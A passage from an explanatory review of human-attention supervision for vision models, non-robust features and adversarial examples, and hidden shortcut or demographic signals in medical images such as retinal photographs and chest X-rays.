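Pani and Yang also trained the model on a uniform map, which gives every patch the same weight. Average success on the ten tasks fell to 57.1%, which they take as evidence that the structure of the gaze matters. But like the random maps for VisFIS, a uniform map itself lowers performance, so the comparison exaggerates the value of gaze. Gaze from a different task would be a fairer control. The uniform map also raised success on the task next to the plate to 70.7%, but made the robot worse at the other nine. The ordinary model may have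 had a problem specific to that task that several kinds of extra training could ease.

### When does it help?

The best-tested condition is λ, which sets how strongly the loss pushes the model to attend where people do. In the robot study, a λ of 0.001 produced the 90.8% average. Raising λ to 0.01 removed almost the whole gain, and with a λ of 10 success fell to 41.6%, about half the rate without gaze. The video models were less sensitive. They did best with a λ of 100 and only slightly worse with 1,000, though these values can't be compared with the robot study's because the losses differ. Human attention seems to help more when the model is free to depart from it, which would make sense if people sometimes look at things the model doesn't need.

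Human attention data probably also helps more when labels are scarce, but the evidence is uneven. Saab and colleagues found no gain with their largest training set, and Linsley and colleagues found that click maps improved ImageNet accuracy more with a smaller set of photos. Kamp and colleagues found that highlights did not help on a task with 549,000 training examples, but they also did not help three of the four models on a task with about 7,000.

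Highlighting may also improve accuracy faster than adding labels. Joshi and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled film reviews and timed online workers, who took about 110 seconds to highlight a review and 141 seconds to label a new one. Half an hour of highlighting, enough for 16 reviews, gave about the same accuracy as 24 hours of labelling, enough for 615. It is hard to believe that 16 highlighted reviews contain that much information. The comparison also put labelling at a disadvantage, since small numbers of labels from the new workers tended to make the classifier worse, perhaps because they judged reviews differently from the original annotators. With 48 hours of work, labelling was the better choice.

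The researchers also found that adding highlights to 5% of the training reviews worked about as well as adding them to all of the reviews, provided they chose reviews in which no word stood out strongly in the ordinary model's attribution map. When they chose reviews at random, highlights for 5% helped somewhat, but highlights for 15% or 50% gave no overall improvement. There is no obvious reason for more highlights to be worse than fewer, so the difference may be random variation between runs. This suggests caution about the results from small amounts of highlighting.

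Human attention should also help when researchers know that the background or context is misleading. Ross and colleagues confirmed this on small artificial images, where someone could mark the misleading pixels exactly. The test on new argument topics is more realistic, since topic words are a known shortcut there, but only one of four models benefited.

None of these studies compared experts with novices, so whether annotators need to know the task is mostly conjecture. The closest evidence comes from the robot experiments. When Pani and Yang replaced their gaze predictor with DeepGaze, which is better suited to predicting how people scan a still picture, average success on the ten tasks was 86.3%, almost the same as with no gaze. The robot may need gaze from people doing something with their hands. But the original predictor also used several video frames at once, which could explain the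 difference.

It also seems reasonable that maps should cover all the evidence, since a map that omits some of it teaches the model to ignore that part. Kamp and colleagues tested this on the hate-speech data, where several people had highlighted each text. They compared highlighting every word anyone had marked with highlighting only the words everyone had marked. The broader version gave larger percentage gains for three of the four models, and they conclude it is the better choice.

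Their own baselines cast doubt on that conclusion. A model trained without highlights should score the same in both comparisons, since the texts and labels are identical. But ModernBERT's baseline was 0.499 in the comparison with broad highlights and 0.547 in the one with narrow highlights. Its final scores were about 0.61 with broad highlights and 0.62 with narrow ones, so the larger gain with broad highlights came from a lower baseline. The same was true of Pythia, whose final scores were about 0.62 with broad highlights and 0.64 with narrow ones. The other two models' final scores were almost the same with either kind.

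## What do models use that people cannot see?

Human-attention supervision depends on people being able to point to the evidence, but they cannot mark a pattern they do not see. Image classifiers seem to rely on many such patterns. Most of what researchers know about them comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model answer wrongly. A photo of a dog changed in this way looks the same to a person, but a network that labelled the original correctly may now label it a cat with high confidence.

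Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial examples often exploit patterns that help to predict the label. If the patterns people cannot see are informative, a model restricted to what people can see will lose accuracy. Another explanation is that networks have faults, which better training would remove. Removing those faults should not reduce accuracy.

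### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if, for some ρ greater than 0:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

E stands for the average over all images. The condition holds if the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A feature is robustly useful if, for some γ greater than 0:

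E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Here δ is a change to the image, from a set of allowed changes that are usually too small for people to notice. For each image, the formula uses the most damaging change. A non-robust feature is useful, but these changes make it point to the wrong class on average.

Non-robust features may be invisible to people, but they keep predicting the label on new photos of the same kind as long as nobody tampers with them. They differ from shortcuts such as the snow behind a polar bear, which anyone can see but which fails on other backgrounds. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for being useful, so it doesn't favor a tail or a pair of ears over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well.

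### One clear sign and a thousand faint ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) invented a task in which faint, hidden features together predict the label better than a visible one. In a version with numbers chosen for illustration, each input has one visible feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, and 1,000 faint features. Each faint feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. The sign of a single faint feature matches the label only 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

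Averaging all 1,000 leaves the centre at 0.1 but divides the standard deviation of the noise by the square root of 1,000, to about 0.032. The centre is then more than three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time.

If an attacker can shift every feature by 0.2, the visible feature falls from 1 to 0.8 at worst and keeps its sign. Its usefulness, as defined, falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Each faint feature goes from 0.1 to −0.1, so together they indicate the wrong class as reliably as they indicated the right one before.

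| What the classifier uses | Accuracy, normal inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 faint features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Visible feature | 95% | 95% |

Combining the two kinds of feature does not avoid the problem. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of normal inputs. The visible feature is wrong on 5% of them, so the classifier must get at least four-fifths of those right, which it can do only by following the faint features instead. After the attack, an input whose visible feature is right looks just like a normal input from the other class whose visible feature is wrong. The classifier therefore gets at least four-fifths of these inputs wrong, and its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. Tsipras and colleagues prove the general rule, where p is how often the visible feature is right:

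accuracy under attack ≤ p / (1 − p) × error rate on normal inputs

A person who saw only the visible feature would mark it as the whole reason for the label. A model trained to rely only on that feature would lose about five points of accuracy, but the attack would no longer change its answers. More training data would not remove this conflict, because it comes from the task itself.

Other tasks don't have to work this way. Ilyas and colleagues describe one where a classifier could be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training still finds a non-robust one. Real photos seem to fall in between. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes, their ordinary network scored 95.3% on normal photos and 0% under attack. Adversarial training, which searches for the most damaging change to each photo and trains the network on the result, produced a network that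 scored 90.8% on normal photos and 70.9% under attack. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve accuracy on normal images when there were few to train on, but reduced it when there were many.

### Labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photos contain useful features that people cannot see. Their experiment had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on normal photos.
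2. Choose a target class for each training photo, and change the photo slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Replace the photo's label with the target class.
4. Train a new network on the changed photos with their new labels, then test it on normal photos with correct labels.

The second step looks for the changed photo x′ that minimises L(x′, t), the first network's loss for the target class t, subject to a limit on the total change:

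‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

For CIFAR-10, the limit ε was 0.5. Each photo is 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so a change of that size, spread evenly, would move each number by about 0.009, or roughly 2 of the 256 levels of brightness. The changed photos look almost the same as the originals, and nearly all the new labels look like mistakes to a person.

The researchers chose the targets at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other. The rule moved every class to the next one on the list, so all birds became "cat" and all deer became "dog". Restricted ImageNet, the second dataset in the table, groups larger photos into nine broad classes such as dogs and birds.

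| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The networks therefore learned a lot about normal photos from examples that would have taught a person either nothing or the wrong names.

The fixed rule gives lower accuracy but better evidence, because a network that learned from the visible features would label a normal bird as a cat and score close to zero. Ilyas and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 network's answers matched the correct labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted labels only 16.2%. The network had relied on the hidden features more often than the visible ones, although both predicted its training labels.

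As a control, they repeated the procedure but made the changes with an adversarially trained network, which relies much less on non-robust features and so should add few of them. The new network then matched the correct labels on 5.8% of photos and the shifted labels on 65.5%, as expected if it had learned what the photos visibly showed.

Different networks also seem to learn similar hidden features. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on relabelled photos made with a ResNet-50. Adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 most often misled the designs that had learned most from these photos.

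In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) infers from the experiment that an attacker could make the same kind of invisible changes to training photos and leave the correct labels in place. A person who checked the photos and labels would find nothing wrong. By symmetry, a network trained on them should give the wrong class chosen by the attacker about 43.7% of the time, for instance by calling cats birds.

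### Taking the hidden features out

If hidden features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training photos should reduce it. To try this, Ilyas and colleagues replaced each training photo with an unrelated one, which they altered until an adversarially trained network represented it in nearly the same way as the original. They then gave it the original's label. The altered photo should contain the features that the network uses, and anything left over from the unrelated photo should not help predict the label.

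A network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 photos scored 85.4% on normal photos. Under attacks of half the usual size it scored 48.2%, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original photos. The researchers also rebuilt photos using an ordinary network instead of a robust one. A network trained on those scored 87.7% on normal photos and less than 1% under attack. The training method was the same each time, so the content of the photos must account for much of the difference.

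However, the rebuilt photos gave only part of the protection. At the full attack size, the network scored 21.9%, compared with 70.9% from adversarial training.

### Why explanations suffer

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, we cannot expect explanations that are "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". In the task with 1,000 faint features, for example, a faithful explanation of the most accurate classifier would list 1,000 numbers, each hardly better than chance as a predictor, and no one would find it convincing. An explanation that cited the visible feature would be plausible but mostly false.

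Ilyas and colleagues argue that tidying up an attribution map after training, so that it looks more sensible, hides features the model uses. They propose building human priors, meaning assumptions about which features people would accept, into training instead. Human-attention supervision is one way to do this. Adversarial training is another, because it assumes that changes too small for people to notice should not matter. It also tends to make gradient maps look more human.

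Human attention maps may be a weak prior for keeping models from using patterns that people cannot see, because the maps only mark locations, and such a pattern can lie exactly where people click.

### Did visible features leak in?

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested whether the changes in the relabelling experiment also strengthened visible features slightly, along with hidden ones. Suppose a visible feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. When the targets are random, the feature is unrelated to the new labels at first. If each change also pushes it by 0.1 towards the target, photos labelled "cat" will have slightly higher values on average, and a network could learn from the difference.

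Goh took ten features from a simple robust classifier and trained another simple classifier on those alone, using the relabelled CIFAR-10 photos. With random targets, it scored 23.5% on normal photos. So visible features can explain some of the 63.3% that Ilyas and colleagues reported, and perhaps more than this, since Goh's features were very simple. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which is close to their result on Restricted ImageNet rather than CIFAR-10.)

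With the fixed rule, the score was 6.8%, worse than guessing, as the cat and dog example would suggest. A dog relabelled "cat" moves only from −1 to −0.9, so a model using the visible feature still learns to associate dogs with the label "cat". Goh found no sign of leakage in this version and concluded that hidden features plausibly explain most of its 43.7% accuracy. That result is therefore better evidence for hidden features than the higher 63.3%.

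### Adversarial examples that carry no feature

Nakkiran's main objection is that some adversarial examples really are faults. To make them, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same photos and searched for changes that would mislead the first network but not the others:

loss = L(first network, target class) + average of L(other networks, true class)

This loss discourages changes that strengthen a genuine feature of the target class, because such changes would probably affect all the networks. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with the fixed rule.

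| Measure | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Misleads the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Misleads a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the relabelled photos: correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the relabelled photos: shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new attack misled its target almost every time, but other networks trained on the changed photos learned nothing useful about normal photos. Even with the standard attack, the network here followed the visible features more often than the hidden ones, the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues found. When Nakkiran used their method of limiting the size of the change, but with a looser limit, the network followed the hidden features slightly more often, by 33.2% to 27.3%. How strongly a network prefers hidden features evidently depends on how the researcher changes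 the photos.

Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile features. The task was to tell all-white images from all-black ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But after a network had trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 reversed nearly all its answers. The network was robust if training stopped early.

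The original researchers, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, accepted these results in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some do, so fixing the faults will not be enough. They also note that Nakkiran's examples don't mislead other networks and that other networks learn nothing from them. This fits their view that attacks carry over between networks because the networks share features.

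Nakkiran also objects that the formal definition of a non-robust feature is too loose, because every dataset would contain some. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, which is that adding a useless, fragile pattern to a visible feature produces something that counts as useful and non-robust. But a network could not have reached 43.7% with such features, because the attack would have changed only the useless part, and the visible part would have taught the wrong label. The experiment is therefore better evidence for hidden features than the definition is.

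### How common is each kind?

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often attacks exploit features and how often they exploit faults. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and compared the copies' combined answer before and after the attack altered a photo. They then divided the difference by the typical difference between normal photos of the original and target classes. A score near 1 means the attack shifted the copies' answer about as much as swapping in a photo of the target class would, while a score near 0 means it affected only the attacked network, which suggests a fault.

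The table shows results for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. The last column covers only the attacks that succeeded.

| Largest change to any pixel value | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The smallest attacks mostly exploit faults, but nearly all attacks at 8/255, a common size in this research, exploit features. The measure attributes whatever the copies share to the data, but networks of the same design could also share faults, so it may overstate the role of features. Crawford and colleagues describe the two kinds as ends of a continuum.

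Two other experiments support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with both kinds of attack. The standard attack gave an accuracy of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule, compared with 11.3% and 7.8% for Nakkiran's kind. Crawford and colleagues also randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the adversarial photos. The attacked network still gave the target class for 95% of the photos made with the standard attack, but went back to the correct class for 86% of those made with Nakkiran's kind.

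The faults and the features also seem to need different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low when its own parameters change slightly. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, it reduced the share of low-scoring attacks at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the attack needed to change the features was no larger than before, averaging 0.38 on the scale where Ilyas and colleagues used 0.5, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. Earlier work found that sharpness-aware minimisation does not lower accuracy on normal photos, whereas adversarial training usually does. This fits the idea that removing features lowers accuracy but removing faults does not.

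### Explanations from inside the network

Some researchers trace adversarial examples to how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then overlap, so activating one partly activates others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that attacks activate many overlapping features at once, and that the average overlap was about twice as large in non-robust models as in robust ones.

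Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this account to non-robust features. A toy network had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Thirty of the features were strong, and the other 70 were thirty times weaker. At all four settings tested, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features after adversarial training. After ordinary training, it dropped none at two of those settings. With fewer features to store, the network overlapped them less. However, Elimadi made features non-robust by making them weak, and the network copied its inputs rather than classifying them. It is still unknown whether image classifiers behave the same way.

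Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compare the range of images that a network accepts as a cat with the range of real cat photos. They started from random noise and altered it until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident in a class. Then they estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied:

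dimension = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance of the images along one direction. The result was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photos of a class. If the images a network would call a cat fill almost the whole space of possible images, any photo of a dog is close to one of them. CLIP had the same problem. The images it matched to a meaningful caption varied in as many directions as those it matched to a string of random letters.

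The comparison probably exaggerates the difference from people. People can recognise cats in drawings and grainy pictures, which sets of ordinary photos leave out, and random noise alone varies in almost every direction. But across 18 networks, those with lower dimensions were also more robust, and even the most robust had dimensions far from that of the real photos. Human attention maps would not obviously help, because people make them for ordinary photos and they don't show how a network should treat noise.

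### Are the hidden features real?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that hidden features help a network predict labels but doubt that they contain much information about what a photo shows. They argue that a truly useful feature should also help with other kinds of learning. They used networks trained on labels to rebuild photos so that they contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They then trained new networks on these photos, each to predict labels, match altered copies of the same photo, fill in missing patches, or remove noise. They tested how well a simple classifier could name objects from what each network had learned.

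They divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same kind of training reached with normal photos, and took the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10, this was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. The non-robust features worked well only when the new network also trained on labels. Similarly, adversarial examples often misled networks of a different design but rarely networks trained in a different way.

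Li and colleagues call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning that they help with only one kind of training. This flaw differs from that of relying on the snow behind a polar bear. The features still predict the labels of new photos, so a classifier that gives them up may lose accuracy. But the results undermine the idea that hidden features are general knowledge about animals and objects that people lack. This may vary by field, since some medical images contain information that doctors cannot see.

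Li and colleagues also concluded that robust features alone may not make a network robust. Networks trained on the rebuilt robust photos had limited resistance to stronger attacks, and almost none if they had learned without labels.

Crawford and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that robust features are partly made of non-robust ones, so ordinary training can pick out the fragile parts and ignore the whole. Their own network, trained on photos rebuilt to keep only robust features, scored 2.0% under attacks of 8/255, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. Most of the successful attacks exploited features rather than faults, so the network had apparently learned non-robust features from photos that were supposed to lack them.

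### Hidden, or just small?

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, had already found evidence for this. They proposed that many non-robust features respond to small visible parts of objects, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to unrelated quirks of the dataset. To test this, they trained a network on photos relabelled with the fixed rule, so that only non-robust features could lead it to the right answer, and then ran it on photos rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network should have done no better than chance, and probably worse, because it had learned to link robust features to the wrong labels.

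It scored 22 to 24% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%, and 11 to 14% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. The overlap is clear on ImageNet and slight on CIFAR-10. Both scores probably understate the overlap, because the misleading visible features lowered them.

If Springer and colleagues are right, meaningful and faithful explanations may conflict less than Ilyas and colleagues suggest. A person might understand a feature that responds to the fine texture of whiskers once someone had isolated and enlarged it, even if a tiny change to that texture looks like noise. But nobody reading an attribution map could understand a thousand such features at once, each with a small effect on the answer.

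## When should a model use features people would not?

Work on non-robust features suggests that removing every feature people cannot see would probably reduce accuracy, so someone has to decide which ones a model may keep. Such a feature can be knowledge that people lack, a shortcut that fails in other settings, or accurate information that the model should not act on. Researchers have found all three in medical images.

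### Sex and heart risk in the retina

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye, including the retinal blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Ophthalmologists cannot tell a patient's sex from one better than chance, according to tests cited in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They predicted age to within 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age every time.

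They then predicted who would have a heart attack or another major cardiovascular event within five years:

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.66 |
| Retinal photograph | 0.70 |
| SCORE, a standard risk calculator | 0.72 |
| SCORE and photograph | 0.72 |
| Age, sex, blood pressure, body mass index and smoking | 0.72 |
| The same five facts and photograph | 0.73 |

The photograph added almost nothing to what a doctor could already calculate, probably because the network mostly picked up known risk factors such as age. The photograph could still be useful when those factors are missing from a patient's records. In one registry of heart patients, fewer than 30% had all the data that the usual calculators need. The AUCs are uncertain, since only 105 of the test patients had an event.

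The result for sex is more surprising, but the test patients came from the same two sources as the training photographs. Later studies got lower scores. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.93, and 78.6% accuracy on patients from elsewhere. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.80 in a mixed group of eye patients. Models can therefore predict sex from retinal photographs, but less accurately in ordinary clinics.

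Part of the difference between men's and women's retinal photographs is simple anatomy. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a statistical model that predicted sex from measured quantities alone, such as the shape of the optic disc and the paths of the vessels, with an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. Women had a more oval disc, more green and blue in the image, and one artery closer to the fovea, the centre of sharp vision.

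Maps of the networks' attention would not have revealed this. Poplin and colleagues showed three ophthalmologists 100 maps for each predicted variable, without the ophthalmologists knowing which variable a map was meant to explain. They agreed that 78% of the maps for sex highlighted the optic disc and 71% the vessels. This suggests where to look, but it doesn't show that the disc's shape matters. For body mass index, 99% of the maps highlighted nothing specific. The maps also came from smaller, weaker networks than the ones that made the best predictions.

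### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from it that seemed to go beyond what human players know. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four became better at solving such positions.

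Four grandmasters are a small sample, but chess has an advantage over medicine as a test of hidden knowledge. The rules determine whether a strange move works, so players can check it without first understanding the idea behind it. The grandmasters' improvement suggests that people miss some features only because nobody has pointed them out yet.

### Hospital markings instead of disease

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that their networks detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks to find out what they relied on. The positive training images were mostly figures from scientific papers and pictures from websites, while the negative ones all came from a single US hospital, so any consistent difference between the two collections predicted the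 label perfectly.

The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the corners of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. To test whether the letters affected predictions, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive X-ray and a negative one. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative X-ray and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had a larger effect than the letters on the positive X-ray, and only four did on the negative one.

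Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image raised the predicted odds about 700-fold, because positive patients tended to be positioned that way. The maps were useful here for choosing what to test, but the swaps provided the evidence.

Even when all the training images came from one region, the Valencia area of Spain, networks still did well on similar images and poorly on others. Some shortcuts may go undetected even when a network is tested at a new hospital. Networks can recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from many hospitals, so if more men than women have COVID-19 everywhere, a network could score well by recognising men.

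Other shortcuts are not tied to a location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets compiled by medical professionals.

### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays from hospitals not used in training, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.98. The networks also predicted race from CT scans and mammograms.

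Gichoya and colleagues tried to explain this by testing possible sources of the signal separately. Most of these figures are for identifying Black patients:

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index only | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body size | 0.65 |
| X-rays, after training on groups with equal rates of disease | 0.75 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, dimmed | 0.96 |

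None of the simple explanations comes close to matching performance on the full X-ray. The 0.75 suggests that disease may matter more than the diagnoses alone indicate, but equalising the groups may also have left fewer images for training.

They also tried to find where the signal was. They removed the coarse structure of the X-rays and kept only fine detail, until radiologists could not tell that the images were X-rays, and the networks still predicted race well. An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), divided each X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks that saw only one square scored 0.87 or 0.88 if it was in the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 if it was in the middle row, and 0.60 to 0.75 if it was in the bottom row.

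This explains why attribution maps did not settle the question. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions the maps highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher. If the same information is available in many places, a map can show which copy the network used without ruling out the others. A map is even less useful when the signal is a property of the whole image. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the number of pixels at each level of grey was enough to identify race, with all the anatomy discarded. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that it was.

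Sutariya and Petersen also cite evidence that technical settings, such as the angle of the X-ray, contribute a lot to the signal. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that predictions of age and sex from heart ultrasound videos worked across institutions, but predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The race predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs* that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

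A network that can predict race does not necessarily use race to diagnose disease. Banerjee and colleagues froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal representation, reaching an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. But Sutariya and Petersen cite later work in which race was about as easy to recover from a network trained only on everyday photos, so learning to diagnose disease may have added little information about race.

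Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found stronger reason for concern in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*. They compared many disease models and measured how much more often each missed disease in one group of patients than in another. Among models that detect fluid around the lungs, the more easily they could recover race from a model, the larger its gap between Black and white patients tended to be (a correlation of 0.71). This does not prove that the models used race, because something else could both make race easier to recover and widen the gap.

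### Useful artifacts

We cannot tell which of these kinds a feature belongs to from how well it predicts. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that researchers also need a category between signal and noise, which he calls artifacts. An artifact contains useful information but is partly a product of the method used to observe or process the world. For example, the flare in a photograph taken towards the sun reveals where the light is, but its shape depends on the lens, and the coloured discs in it are not objects in the scene.

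Buckner's other example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Adding up smooth waves to approximate a sudden jump in a signal produces an overshoot next to the jump. The overshoot accurately marks where the jump is but gives the wrong height, so whether to use it depends on which of the two someone needs to know. Similarly, traces of how a hospital takes its X-rays might help an administrator work out where an image came from but mislead a doctor.

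Buckner connects this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Call something "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald seen so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", and the riddle is why we expect emeralds to be green after that date. The COVID-19 networks are a practical example. In their training data, "has COVID-19" and "comes from a paper or website" described exactly the same X-rays, so the labels fit both equally well.

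W. V. Quine argued that evolution made people notice properties, such as green, that had helped their ancestors make predictions. Buckner points out that this gives people some reason to trust the features they notice, but no reason to think that all others are useless. For instance, evolution did not prepare people to predict how proteins fold, and networks may do it better partly by using patterns that people cannot grasp. A feature can also be real even if people cannot perceive it, as with the colours that some birds see and humans cannot.

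Buckner therefore proposes investigating hidden features instead of accepting or rejecting them all. Researchers could ask which design choices produce a feature, whether very different methods also find it, and whether changing it has the expected effects. Li and colleagues found that non-robust features help mainly with one kind of training, which counts against those features on the second question.

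### Which features should a model keep?

**Does it hold across sites and over time?** The letters on the COVID-19 X-rays fail this test. The retinal signal for sex passes, though it is weaker than the original 0.97 suggested. The signal for race also passes, at least in chest X-rays, so a feature can be stable and still unwanted. Differences in when images were taken can also create shortcuts. The Spanish X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from different periods, so a change in equipment could have revealed the diagnosis.

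**Is it tied to the cause?** A feature can be good evidence of a disease without causing it. Cloudy areas in the lungs are an effect of pneumonia, but they appear and clear up with it, while the letter in the corner stays the same when the patient recovers. Risk factors are harder to classify. A patient's age does not change on recovery either, yet ageing affects both the blood vessels and the risk of a heart attack. The useful question is whether a plausible path connects the feature to the disease and would still exist at another hospital. Race may be related to disease through differences in living conditions or care, but these vary between places, and the X-ray does not show which of them apply to a patient.

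People can check some of the unfamiliar features a model uses. For example, they can measure the shape of the optic disc or play out a chess idea. *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery* describes another method. A network sorted retinal scans into groups without medical labels, then two independent teams of specialists looked at ten scans from each group and described what they had in common. Such checks can turn a hidden feature into one that people can use. But a failed check is weak evidence against a feature, since people may have measured the wrong thing.

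Whether a model should use features people would not depends partly on who is harmed when it is wrong. A bad chess idea loses a game, but a model that wrongly calls a patient healthy can leave that patient without treatment, which is why *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* focuses on this error. And if a model misjudged X-rays because of a patient's race, a radiologist looking at the same images could not see why.

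The first three criteria help to decide whether a feature is reliable evidence, while how serious an error would be determines how much proof to demand before using it. A hidden feature that could harm one group should need much stronger proof than one that suggests a chess move. Suppressing such a harmful feature may still not be the best response. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove race from medical images without ruining them, and recommend checking models' results by race and designing models to equalise outcomes. But results that are equal at one hospital may not be equal at another. In 5 of the 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic that Yang and colleagues tested, models that were fairer on familiar data tended to be less fair on new data.

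### What would expert gaze have kept?

Training on experts' gaze applies a different criterion, which is whether experts look at the place where the feature is. Its likely effects on the four cases are:

| Case | Would probably keep | Would probably remove |
|---|---|---|
| Retina | Signs of sex and heart risk in the disc and vessels | Signals spread across the background |
| Chess | New ideas about pieces that grandmasters already study | Ideas that depend on squares they ignore |
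| COVID-19 | Signs of disease in the lungs, but also sharpness and contrast | Shoulders and image borders |
| Race | Signals inside the lungs | Signals outside the lungs |

The table omits the letters on the COVID-19 X-rays because training a model on radiologists' gaze might not stop it from using them. A radiologist may look at a letter to check which side is which, and an eye tracker would record that as attention. If radiologists instead highlighted the evidence for their diagnosis, they would leave the letter out.

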